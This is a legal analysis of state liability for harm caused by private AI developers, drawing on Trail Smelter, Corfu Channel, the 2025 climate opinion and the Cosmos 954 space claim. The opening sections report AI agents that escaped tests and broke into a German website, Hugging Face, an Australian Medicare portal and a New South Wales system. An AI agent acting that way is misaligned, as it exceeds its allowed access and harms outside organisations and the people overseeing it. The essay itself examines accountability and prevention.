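The emails presented to parliament cover what the Australian government and OpenAI knew, but not what the US government knew. The risk was less obvious on 18 June than it became a few weeks later. OpenAI's agents had already taken over the German website, and Anthropic's had already broken into other organisations' systems, but neither company had disclosed this. As Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* notes, companies could decide whether to report such incidents. The United States could say that it had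 received no warning. Australia could answer that a government with several of the world's most capable laboratories on its territory should have required them to report, and should not benefit from its failure to do so.

Australia's own legal position would hinder a claim against the United States. In a 2017 statement on international law in cyberspace, Australia accepted that a state might be unable to prevent all malicious use of computers on its territory. It expected a state to take reasonable steps if it was aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and able to stop it. An unreported test by a private company would not meet those conditions, because Washington may have been unaware of it and a company's conduct is not in itself an internationally wrongful act.

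It is easier to establish what the government could have required, because OpenAI has since done some of it voluntarily. In late September another of its agents hacked a New South Wales government system, and the new alarm allowed the company to tell the state within 48 hours. An American rule requiring such alarms could have spared Australia most of the 84-day wait. But the alarm did not keep the agent out of the New South Wales system, so it might not have prevented the June breach either. Requiring companies to run such evaluations on stored copies of web pages would have been more likely to prevent it, but would have made the test less realistic.

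Australia might therefore have a stronger claim over the delay than over the breach. By late July American officials knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. The officials had good reason to ask what else the agents had done and to make sure any foreign victims were told. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 11 or 12 August. If it had told an American official then and the official had kept quiet, Australia would have a plausible complaint about the delay over the following month.

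### Damage and forum

Australia could claim the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the server, though it might not recover all of it. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $378,890.59 in compensation for unlawful activities on a strip of Costa Rican wetland. The court excluded the regular salaries of officials who had dealt with the problem, because Costa Rica would have paid them anyway. Permanent staff likewise did much of the Australian work.

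The United States could also argue that Australia contributed to its own loss. The 2001 articles allow a reduction in reparation when the injured state's negligence contributed to the injury. The portal was a dated system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government platform. Since the flaw existed before the agent found it, Australia would eventually have had to pay to fix it anyway.

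The remaining sum would be too small to influence American policy, and an apology from Washington would probably be worth more to Australia. Only a treaty with penalties for near misses, like those Weil proposes for companies, would let a court consider the harm an agent could have done by running instructions on a government server, and not just the test file.

Australia would also struggle to find a court that could hear a claim against the United States. Australia accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with reservations, but the United States no longer does and would have to consent to the case. In an Australian court, the United States could claim sovereign immunity. Australia's Foreign States Immunities Act makes an exception for death, personal injury and damage to tangible property, but only where the foreign state's act or omission took place in Australia.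 Nobody was injured, the portal's files are not tangible property, and any American failure to regulate took place in the United States. Suing OpenAI would avoid the immunity problem, though Hall noted in September that nobody had yet gone to court over this kind of autonomous hack.

### Proving which AI system did it

Australia knows what happened largely because OpenAI told it. Kwon accepted at the October hearing that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email. Albanese asked investigators to find out why the government's systems had not detected it.

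A victim that detects an intrusion can still struggle to identify whose system was responsible. Hugging Face detected the July attack and reconstructed more than 17,000 events from it, but could not identify the model. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

The source of an attack is hard to identify because the victim and the developer each hold half of the evidence. A victim's logs usually record times, network addresses and the commands that reached its machines. The addresses may lead only to a cloud provider or a relay that thousands of customers use. The speed and style of the commands may suggest an AI agent, but many companies' models could produce similar ones, and a criminal could be running any of them. The developer has records of the task it set, the model it used and each action the model took.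 Investigators can be confident about the source once they match the two sets of records. The test file on the Medicare server could help them do this, because OpenAI's records should show the model creating it at the time recorded on the server.

If OpenAI had stayed silent, Australia would probably have had no claim against anyone, because it did not know about the breach. Such silence is a realistic possibility. According to iDNES.cz's *AI agent pronikl do vládního portálu a získal neoprávněný přístup k souborům*, a Czech report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI disclosed some incidents late because it had discovered them late, and others because it had at first decided not to disclose them. A larger disaster would be harder to overlook, but the victims might still not know what had caused the failures they saw.

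Australia could also struggle to get evidence if the United States government stayed silent. Australian police can request American evidence under a treaty on legal assistance in criminal matters, but only for a criminal investigation, and they have not opened one. The treaty also lets the United States refuse a request that would harm its security or similar essential interests. Australia often asks American intelligence agencies for help in tracing cyberattacks, but in this case those agencies would be working for the defendant, the United States.

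An international court could make some allowance for this. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, over British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when the other state has exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lies. But it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusions against it for refusing. A home state that classified a laboratory's logs might be treated similarly unless a treaty set a stricter rule.

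### How different facts would change the claim

Suppose the agent had shut down an emergency dispatch system during the same test and 300 people had died. The damage would be undeniable, and Australia could claim for the deaths as well as its costs. Most states that accept a rule of sovereignty would also consider the effect on a government function serious enough to violate it. But the agent would still have been acting for a private company, and Washington would still have to consent to a case in the International Court of Justice. The exception for deaths in Australia's immunity law would not clearly help either, because the American officials' failure to act would have taken place in Washington rather than in Australia. Australia would have a stronger due diligence claim than in the actual case only if the American government could have foreseen an accident of this kind. The larger harm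 would mainly increase the political pressure on Washington to negotiate.

A warning would help Australia more with the law. Suppose that in May OpenAI had told a federal agency about the German website, and that the agency had the power to suspend similar tests but did nothing. Australia could then show that the United States knew of the risk and had a practical way to reduce it. It would have a good argument that the United States breached its duty of due diligence, even though the June intrusion did little harm. To get compensation, Australia would also have to show with sufficient certainty that a suspension would have prevented the intrusion. Bosnia's claim for compensation from Serbia failed on this point. Australia could easily show this for a suspension of all tests on the live internet, but not for a request for better monitoring. It would also need proof of the warning, much of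 which the United States government would hold.

If the developer had been Chinese, the formal test of attribution would be the same, but Australia would probably interpret the facts differently. Alpert expects that Australia would treat a hack by a Russian or Chinese entity as a deliberate political act. It might cite China's intelligence law, which requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. But a general duty to cooperate does not prove that anyone ordered the breach, and an AI agent that had strayed from a research task would leave much the same traces on the server as one sent to spy.

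A mistake could also put Australia in breach of international law. A state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of having misjudged the facts, and Australia might take them against China for an intrusion that turned out to be a private accident. A due diligence claim would be safer because Australia would not have to show that Beijing ordered the intrusion. China's close supervision of its AI companies might strengthen such a claim, since a government with more control over its developers can reasonably be expected to prevent more harm. Australia would still need the developer's logs, and a Chinese laboratory might be less willing than OpenAI to send an email like the one that started the inquiry.

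## Trail Smelter and the duty to prevent cross-border harm

The duty that Australia could have accused the United States of breaching goes back to the Trail Smelter case, in which Canada answered to the United States in the 1930s for a private company's fumes. International courts and lawyers later developed the case into the modern duty of due diligence. Trail Smelter is the closest precedent for holding a home state responsible for harm caused by a private AI developer.

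### The smelter and the arbitration

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company ran a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. The smelter expanded in the 1920s, and by 1930 it was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day, some of which drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State. A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it had done damage, and paid some farmers. The settlements stopped after August 1928, when residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent.

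That same month the two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing body that handles disputes along their border. The commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. It also recommended that the company finish a set of plants to turn the sulphur into acid, a project the company expected to cost more than $10 million. The commission had no power to impose any of this, and in 1933 the American government complained that the damage was continuing.

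In a 1935 convention between the two countries, Canada undertook to "cause to be paid" the $350,000, wording that meant it could have the company pay. The countries also agreed to have a tribunal rule on any later damage. Its members were a Belgian chairman, an American and a Canadian, and its two awards appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4% of that, for damage to land and timber between January 1932 and October 1937.

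Most of the claim failed for lack of proof or because the loss was too remote. The United States had not shown that the fumes harmed livestock or damaged property in the town of Northport. Local businesses had lost trade because their customers had become poorer, but the tribunal considered this too indirect to compensate. A tribunal that took the same view of an AI catastrophe would leave much of the loss uncompensated. If a model shut down a bank, the bank could claim, but shops that lost sales because their customers could not pay that week probably could not.

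The tribunal was less strict about proof of the amount of damage. Neither government had surveyed the forest at the start of 1932, so nobody knew exactly how much timber the fumes had killed since then. The tribunal estimated it from older surveys, on the principle that a claimant who has proved the injury and its cause need only show the amount approximately. This principle would help a state that could prove its hospitals had stopped working but could not put an exact figure on the loss.

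After three years of experiments with balloons, aircraft and sulphur recorders, the tribunal set permanent limits on emissions in 1941. The hourly maximum depended on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air, and in the worst conditions it was zero. The company had to send both governments monthly summaries and let their inspectors in. The United States had also asked for a fixed payment whenever sulphur readings passed a certain level, even if the sulphur did no damage. The tribunal refused because it thought such payments would hamper the smelter unnecessarily. They would have worked much like the penalties for near misses that Weil proposes for AI.

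Emissions fell from about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month in 1930 to 3,400 in 1932, partly because of the Depression, but were back up to 6,800 by 1935. The tribunal found that no damage occurred between October 1937 and October 1940. Compensation can hardly have been the main reason for the improvement, since the two sums together came to $428,000, less than a twentieth of what the company expected to spend on its acid plants. The prospect of binding limits probably mattered more, and the company could sell the recovered sulphur as fertiliser.

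### Canada's duty for a private company

In its 1941 award, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and the claimant proves the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct and told the Canadian government to make sure the company complied. Canada did not own the smelter, and the tribunal did not ask whether Canadian officials had been careless.

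Supporters of state liability for AI can draw on this, but the case is a weak precedent in some respects. Canada had already accepted in the convention that it was responsible for the damage. The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied on disputes between American states, such as Georgia's suit against copper smelters in Tennessee. It also pointed out that an American company might one day damage Canadian property, which gave both countries an interest in a fair rule. A country without a frontier AI laboratory cannot offer the United States or China that kind of reciprocity.

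### Corfu Channel and the prevention articles

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The court relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

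This rule is not limited to pollution, so it could apply to an AI system that breaks into foreign computers. The claimant might not have to identify the developer if it could prove that the home state knew what was happening. The court held, however, that a state's control of its territory is not enough to prove that knowledge.

Albania disputed the court's power to set compensation and took no part in that stage of the case. In December 1949 the court awarded Britain £843,947, which Albania did not pay. Britain hoped to collect from Albanian gold that German forces had looted from Rome and the Allies had recovered. Italy claimed the same gold, and in 1954 the court declined to rule on Italy's claim because Albania had not consented. The gold stayed in London until after the fall of communism. In 1992 Albania agreed to pay $2 million and Britain agreed to release the gold, and they completed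 the exchange in 1996. After inflation, the payment was worth roughly an eighth of the original award. Britain might not have received even that much if it had not been holding the gold.

The International Law Commission turned the duty to prevent harm into detailed rules in 2001, separate from the articles on state responsibility it finished that year. The prevention articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. They count a low probability of disastrous harm as such a risk, so the definition suits frontier AI. Under the articles, a state must require prior authorisation for the activity and an assessment of the risk. It must notify the states likely to be affected, consult them about preventive measures, and warn them without delay of an emergency. It may withhold information vital to its national security or to the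 protection of industrial secrets, but it must still cooperate in good faith.

Governments have never turned the prevention articles into a treaty, though courts cite them as evidence of customary law. The articles apply only to harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. The drafters had factories and dams in mind, and a home state could argue that computer code crossing a border is not a physical consequence. A claimant would have a reasonable answer if a model had shut down a power grid, but a weaker one if it had only copied files.

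### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign that law students started and Vanuatu led. The opinion is not binding, but it interprets law that is. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) describes the duty to regulate private actors as the opinion's unifying theme.

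Some governments told the court that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emitted. The court answered in its opinion that the breach is the state's own failure to regulate those companies with due diligence, which can include granting licences for fossil fuel exploration and subsidising fossil fuels. By analogy, a claimant in an AI case could cite a government's licence for a training run or its tax credit for a data centre as part of its failure to regulate.

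The court also said that due diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. The more probable and serious the possible harm, the more the state must do. Richer and better-organised states must do more, which would put the United States and China under the most demanding standard for AI. A state must also actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, so a government could not protect itself by declining to test its developers' models.

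The court held that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventive action. It agreed with an earlier opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a low threshold, and reports of AI agents escaping from tests would probably meet it.

The court was more cautious about compensation, which a state owes only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the injury. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could ever prove such a link for climate change, and others' argument that the court should presume one. It held that a state cannot avoid its share of responsibility just because others also contributed to the damage, and that an injured state may pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing the rest.

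A state claiming for AI harm would find part of this easier than a state claiming for climate harm, because a single model might have done all the damage. But it would still have to link the damage to the home state's failure to regulate, and Bosnia's claim for compensation from Serbia failed at that step.

So far the opinion has influenced legal argument more than the conduct of the largest emitters. Foster notes that the United States remains bound by customary law on climate change even after leaving the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty. Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly to seek a resolution putting the opinion into practice, and in early 2026 the American government lobbied other countries against the resolution. No state is known to have obtained compensation based on the opinion.

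### A due diligence test for an AI home state

These authorities suggest that a tribunal would consider six factors after an AI catastrophe. The table applies them to a government that licenses frontier training and to one that has repealed its rules.

| | What the claimant would ask | Government that licenses training | Government that has repealed its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Did officials know of the danger, or could they have found out? | Its licence files record what it knew | Its old rules show that it once recognised the danger |
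| Capacity | Could it have reduced the danger? | Yes, by refusing or suspending the licence | Probably, since it had the powers before |
| Risk assessment | Did anyone study the danger to other countries beforehand? | Yes, if the licence required it | Only if the developer chose to |
| Notification | Did it warn the countries at risk? | It could pass on what developers report | It might learn of an accident from the victim |
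| Regulation | Did binding rules cover the activity? | Yes, if they extended to internal tests | Only if other laws filled the gap |
| Enforcement | Did inspectors check, and could they stop the work? | Depends on the inspections | There would be little to enforce |

A licensing system would not be enough if the government failed to enforce it. Suppose that a regulator approves a training run on condition that the company tests the model on an isolated network, but no inspector ever visits the laboratory, and the model escapes through an ordinary internet connection. The claimant could use the licence condition to prove that the government had foreseen the accident and knew how to prevent it. If an inspector had checked the network properly and the model had escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, the government would probably have done its duty.

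The United States moved towards the other model in 2025. In January, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. According to Martin and Kelly in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the plan of July 2025 went further by calling for the repeal of federal and state regulations that hinder AI development. They argue that this raises the danger by removing constraints and encouraging an arms race with China.

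Repealing a rule is not in itself a breach, because a state may choose how it meets its duty. American lawyers could argue that the reporting requirements had achieved little and that voluntary testing by the companies worked better. This defence would be much stronger if the government had studied the danger to other countries before repealing the rules. Each new incident would weaken it. Before the summer of 2026, officials might have claimed that an agent escaping from a test and breaking into outside computers was a theoretical concern, but they could no longer do so once the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions became public.

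A claimant could most easily prove a breach of the duties to notify and to assess risk, since it would only have to show that no warning or study existed. In 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the environmental risk. But Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm, so Costa Rica paid nothing. A claimant in an AI case might similarly receive no compensation even if it won a ruling that the home state had failed to assess a dangerous training run.

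The analogy with pollution may also fail. The court's climate opinion concerns harm to the environment, which does not include an attack on a hospital's computers. The Corfu Channel rule covers any violation of another state's rights, but only if the home state knew of it. A claimant would want to combine the wide scope of Corfu Channel with the lower threshold of the environmental cases, which require only a foreseeable risk. No international court has yet done this for AI.

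### Whether states must already regulate extinction risk

Druzin and colleagues apply their argument for an existing duty to regulate AI to the most extreme danger, human extinction. They start by noting that there is no agreement on how likely it is. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They acknowledge that most experts who warn of extinction do not consider it likely, but think it is too uncertain to dismiss. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that has spread from environmental protection to any existential risk, and they use it to interpret the right to life.

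Abungu relies on the right to life alone and applies it only to the United States, which ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1992. Article 6 of the covenant protects life. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interprets this as a duty to take adequate measures against reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from companies. A state can breach the duty before anyone dies. To show that the danger is foreseeable, Abungu cites a 2023 strategy document in which the White House acknowledged an existential risk from the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). He takes his standard for adequate measures from the European Court of Human Rights, which expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities.

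Both arguments depend on points that governments dispute. The climate opinion only partly supports Druzin and colleagues. The court, discussing environmental harm, held that precaution guides what due diligence requires "where applicable". It did not declare precaution a general principle that creates duties by itself in every field. Martin and Kelly cite the same passages and consider precaution "surely applicable" to artificial general intelligence, but they use it to argue for a new treaty. The usual statement of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, calls only for cost-effective measures, so a government could accept the principle and still argue that stopping its laboratories would cost too much.

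The duty to people abroad is just as contested. According to the Human Rights Committee, a state must protect people outside its territory if activities inside it have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on their lives. The United States has long rejected this view and also disputes that the covenant requires it to protect people from private companies. The committee's interpretations are influential but do not bind governments. If the United States is right only about people abroad, the covenant would require it to protect Americans from its laboratories but would give Kenya no claim.

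Human rights law and environmental law also differ on how likely the harm must be. The European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk to life. Abungu says the court has treated long-standing risks as immediate, and he thinks the arrival of systems like ChatGPT made the danger from AI real enough. But a judge who heard respected experts call the danger fanciful might disagree. A court following the environmental cases would consider probability and severity together, so a small chance of an enormous disaster could be enough.

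A claimant would therefore have a stronger case if it relied on the kind of accident that has already happened. It could cite the 2026 incidents to show that agents escape from tests and break into foreign systems, and argue that a more capable agent could do the same to a hospital or a power grid. Officials would struggle to deny that such an escape is foreseeable, though they can easily deny that extinction is.

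Unlike most claims against the United States, one based on Abungu's argument could be heard by an international body, because the United States has accepted the committee's procedure for complaints by other states that have also accepted it. The committee can only make recommendations, though Abungu thinks international embarrassment can influence a government. China has not ratified the covenant, so this route cannot be used against it.

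### What a careful government does not owe

A larger weakness of due diligence as a basis for compensation is that it requires a government only to make reasonable efforts, not to succeed. If a government meets this standard and a catastrophe happens anyway, it owes nothing and the victims bear the loss.

In the earlier invented example, restraint would cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If a court treated that restraint as due diligence, a government that adopted it would owe nothing if the catastrophe happened anyway. People abroad, who would suffer 80% of the harm, would still face an expected loss of $8 billion a year with no right to compensation.

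The government would also have little reason to go beyond the standard. Suppose another $3 billion a year would reduce the probability from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm, $1 billion of it at home. A government that had already met the standard would save only the $1 billion, so it would not spend the $3 billion. Under strict liability with full collection, it would save the whole $5 billion. A court could raise the standard, which the climate opinion allows as knowledge improves. But the court would have to know which extra precautions were worth their cost, and that is hard to judge for a technology that changes every few months.

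Even a careless government might not have to pay compensation. In the example, restraint prevents only half of all catastrophes. A claimant that proved only a lack of restraint would have shown an even chance that the government could have prevented the disaster, which is probably too uncertain to establish causation. To win compensation, the claimant would need evidence of how the accident happened and which missing precaution would have stopped it.

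The Trail tribunal ordered an indemnity for any future damage in Washington State, even if the smelter obeyed every limit, but only once the two governments had agreed on how to handle such claims. Negotiators of an AI treaty could adopt the same rule without that condition. States have already accepted liability without fault for damage from falling satellites.

The results of the two cases were very different:

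| | Trail Smelter | Corfu Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who claimed | The United States, against Canada | Britain, against Albania |
| Standard | Responsibility that Canada had accepted by treaty, and from 1941 a duty to prevent serious harm by fumes | A duty not to knowingly allow harmful use of territory |
| Proof | Sulphur recorders, field surveys and expert testimony | Circumstantial evidence that Albania knew of the mines |
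| Payment | $350,000 by agreement and $78,000 by award | $2 million in 1996, after an award of £843,947 in 1949 |
| Change in conduct | Acid plants, hourly emission limits and inspections | None clearly due to the judgment; Britain had already swept the mines itself |

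## The Cosmos 954 crash and the Space Liability Convention

Since 1972 the Space Liability Convention has made governments liable for the damage that satellites and rockets launched from their territory do on the ground, even if a private company launched them and nobody was careless. It is the closest existing law to what supporters of state liability want for AI. Canada is the only country to have made a claim under it, after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978.

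### How the convention works

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) places liability on the launching state. A state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several. If Kenya bought a launch on an Indian rocket, both countries would be liable for the satellite.

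The convention does not mention private launches, but the state whose territory a company launches from is liable. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. Pedrazzi (2008) explains in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* that most lawyers think this attributes all private space activity to the company's national state, which is a large exception to the ordinary rules of attribution. The clause was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private activity in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow it. With a similar clause in an AI treaty, Australia would not have had to show that OpenAI's conduct was attributable to the United States.

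The launching state has absolute liability (strict liability with almost no defences) for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. It escapes liability only to the extent that the claimant state or its people caused the damage on purpose or through gross negligence. The text makes no exception for sabotage by someone else, so a government would apparently have to pay even if a foreign hacker had crashed the satellite. If one satellite damages another in space, the launching state is liable only if it or someone it answers for was at fault. Pedrazzi describes the people protected by absolute liability as innocent victims, whereas satellite operators have chosen a risky business.

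When several states launch an object together, a claimant can demand full compensation from any of them. The state that pays can then recover from the others, and the launching states may agree in advance how to split the cost.

Only a state can bring a claim, for its own losses or for those of its people. It must do so within one year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. Its people need not first try the launching state's courts. If the two governments have not settled within a year of the claim, either can demand a claims commission. Each side appoints one member, and the two sides choose the chairman together. If one side refuses to take part, the chairman decides alone.

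The commission's award binds the two states only if both have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation, though the commission must publish it. Paul Dembling, a former general counsel of NASA, wrote in the Journal of Space Law in 1978 that the drafters hoped publicity would press governments to accept the result. A state can also declare in advance that awards will bind it in disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. Ireland did so, but neither the Soviet Union nor the United States did. According to a 1971 United Nations report, Canada gave up an amendment it had proposed once the General Assembly's draft resolution mentioned this option. Canada still abstained in the final vote on the convention, but joined it a few years later.

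### The crash and the claim

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a reactor-powered satellite, in September 1977 to track American warships by radar. According to Dembling, after about two months Soviet operators usually moved such satellites into a higher orbit, where the reactor would stay for hundreds of years. This time the manoeuvre failed. American radar followed the satellite down, but the Soviet government did not warn Canada.

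The satellite broke up on 24 January 1978. According to Health Canada's *COSMOS 954*, it scattered radioactive material over 124,000 square kilometres, an area nearly the size of England. Canadian and American teams searched until October and recovered an estimated 0.1% of the power source. Some of the fragments they found were radioactive enough to kill, but nobody was hurt.

Canada presented its claim a year after the crash. Its statement of claim, which appears in the Japanese space agency JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), puts the total cost of the operation at almost C$14 million, but Canada asked for C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and waived interest and the American costs.

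The main legal difficulty was that the convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and the satellite had landed on almost empty land. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had made the land unfit for use and so damaged property, and that it had a duty to search to prevent further harm. It also argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by entering its airspace. Schwartz and Berlin consider this argument extremely weak, because a harmless and accidental intrusion would probably not earn even nominal damages. Their view would not help a state in Australia's position, whose only visible damage was a test file on a server.

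The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980. In April 1981 they signed a protocol under which the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

### What the Soviet Union admitted and why it paid

The Soviet Union admitted that the debris came from its satellite, so Canada had no trouble proving the source. A Soviet delegate confirmed the debris's origin at the United Nations within three weeks of the crash, and the Soviet embassy in Ottawa did so in writing that May.

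The Soviet Union never explicitly recognised its liability, as Pedrazzi notes. The protocol published by the Government of Canada (1981) settles "all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite and mentions neither liability nor the convention.

The protocol gives no reason for the payment either, so any explanation rests on circumstantial evidence. The convention probably helped, since the Soviet Union had accepted absolute liability and could dispute only whether a clean-up counted as damage. The Soviet Union also had a political reason to close the matter. In March 1978 a CIA analyst wrote in the memo *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* that Soviet press commentary showed concern about public condemnation. The memo also describes an apparent gentlemen's agreement at the UN's space committee to keep the superpowers' military satellites off the agenda. After the crash, Canada,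 Japan, Sweden and West Germany raised nuclear satellites there. C$3 million was a small price to end a dispute that drew attention to a secret programme. But the memo predates Canada's claim by ten months, so it cannot show why Moscow eventually paid.

Canada's reasons for accepting half are a little clearer. *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* (Cohen, 1981) quotes an official as saying, "This is the best deal we could get". According to a note in *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), the governments considered earlier lump-sum settlements, politics and the prospect of longer talks. From early 1980, Canada could have demanded a claims commission, but the Soviet Union would have been free to reject its award.

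Canada thus collected just under 50% of its claim and about 21% of the full cost of the search. The first figure is close to the collection rate at which restraint became worthwhile in the earlier hypothetical example, but it excludes the costs that Canada chose not to claim. Yet this was an easy case by the standards of international law, because a treaty was in force, the defendant admitted the debris was its own, and any large country could have paid the bill.

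After the crash, the Soviet Union stopped launching the satellites for about two years. It resumed in 1980 with a redesigned reactor that could eject its fuel to burn up high in the atmosphere. It made this change before it agreed to pay Canada, so the crash and the bad publicity were more likely causes than the compensation. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space, under which compensation includes the cost of search and clean-up. The principles are not binding, but they support Canada's interpretation of damage.

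### Whether anyone else has claimed

In 2008 Pedrazzi reported that states had brought only one claim under the convention and had never set up a claims commission. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, still describes Cosmos 954 as the convention's only application, although 100 countries had ratified it by November 2024.

Many objects have fallen in the meantime, but they have done very little damage. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper report that parts of one country's rockets or satellites had turned up in another in at least 45 cases, and that the only casualty was a cow in Cuba. When the American space station Skylab fell on Australia that year, NASA's general counsel promised that the United States would pay for any damage. Nobody reported any, and Australia made no claim. In 2024, discarded equipment from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house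 in Florida. The convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, so the family claimed from NASA under American law.

No state has brought a claim under the rule for damage in space either. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working one that belonged to the American company Iridium, and neither government brought a claim under the convention. The United States would have had to prove fault, and Pedrazzi points out that no clear standard of care exists for operating in orbit. The Iridium satellite had also gone up on a Russian rocket, which complicated any American claim by making Russia one of the satellite's launching states too.

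This record is little evidence of how a government would respond to an enormous bill. Unlike most of the nuclear treaties, the convention has no cap on compensation, but no state has had to pay more than C$3 million under it.

### Licences and insurance for private launches

The convention has influenced national law more than it has influenced disputes between states. Pedrazzi reports that various spacefaring countries now require private operators to get a licence and accept supervision. He thinks these laws reach widely because governments want to protect themselves against liability.

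The British system is the simpler example. Under the Outer Space Act of 1986, a British company needs a licence to launch or operate a satellite, and it must indemnify the government against claims arising from its activities. This is recourse in the same sense as for AI developers. The indemnity was originally unlimited, but Parliament allowed caps after the industry complained that no company could insure an unlimited risk. The regulator has usually set the cap at €60 million for ordinary satellite missions. The Space Industry Act of 2018 applies a similar system of licences, insurance and indemnities to launches from Britain.

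American companies need a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, which sets how much insurance they must buy by estimating the largest loss to the public that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The company must insure against that loss, up to $500 million, and the policy must also cover the government. If claims exceed the insurance, the government commits to asking Congress for money to pay up to the next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, which is now roughly $4 billion. The company must pay for any loss above that.

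Liability does not explain all of this. The Outer Space Treaty would require states to authorise and supervise private space activity even if they owed no compensation. Governments also want to protect their own people from exploding rockets. The United States controlled private launches before its first launch law of 1984, and officials applied the rules on arms exports to a private launch from Texas in 1982. The insurance and indemnity clauses owe much more to liability, because their main purpose is to decide who bears the cost of a claim. The official title of the British act refers to securing compliance with the country's international obligations, so the treaties were the stated reason for that law.

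The American example should worry supporters of state liability for AI. Congress added the government's share of the risk in 1988, partly to help American launch companies compete with Europe's Ariane rocket, whose operator had similar protection. A government that answers to foreign states for its companies will supervise them, but it may also carry part of their risk to keep them in business. Tran's objection that public guarantees leave taxpayers with the losses applies here. The cost has been tolerable for rockets because accidents are small and the regulator can estimate them, but nobody can calculate a one in ten million loss for a frontier AI model.

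The British experience also suggests that insurance rules can keep out small companies. In *Space Liability*, a set of short notes by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, Makapela warns that the cost of insurance could hinder newcomers in developing countries. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring insurance only for the largest training runs, since only rich companies can afford the computing for those anyway.

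### Choosing the liable state for an AI system

An AI treaty could keep much of the convention. Governments could still bring claims against each other, and the one-year limit would still start only when the victim had identified the source, giving investigators time to match the logs. The treaty could also keep both standards of liability. A home state would be strictly liable if a model shut down a hospital, but liable only for fault if its developer's agents damaged another developer's test network.

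The definition of a launching state is harder to adapt to AI. A rocket takes off from one place on a known date, but an AI developer can have its headquarters in one country, train a model in a second and sell access to it in a hundred others. The location of the developer matters less than who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

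Negotiators could choose among four tests:

| Test | Liable state | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company seat | Where the developer has its headquarters | Easy to identify and able to license the developer | The developer could move |
| Place of training | Where the data centre stands | Can inspect the building or cut the power | May know nothing about the model |
| Place of deployment | Where the harmful copy ran | Can order the operator to stop | Could be the victim's own country |
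| Control of weights | Where the person or company able to restrict the model is based | Liability follows the power to prevent harm | Nobody can restrict a model that anyone can download |

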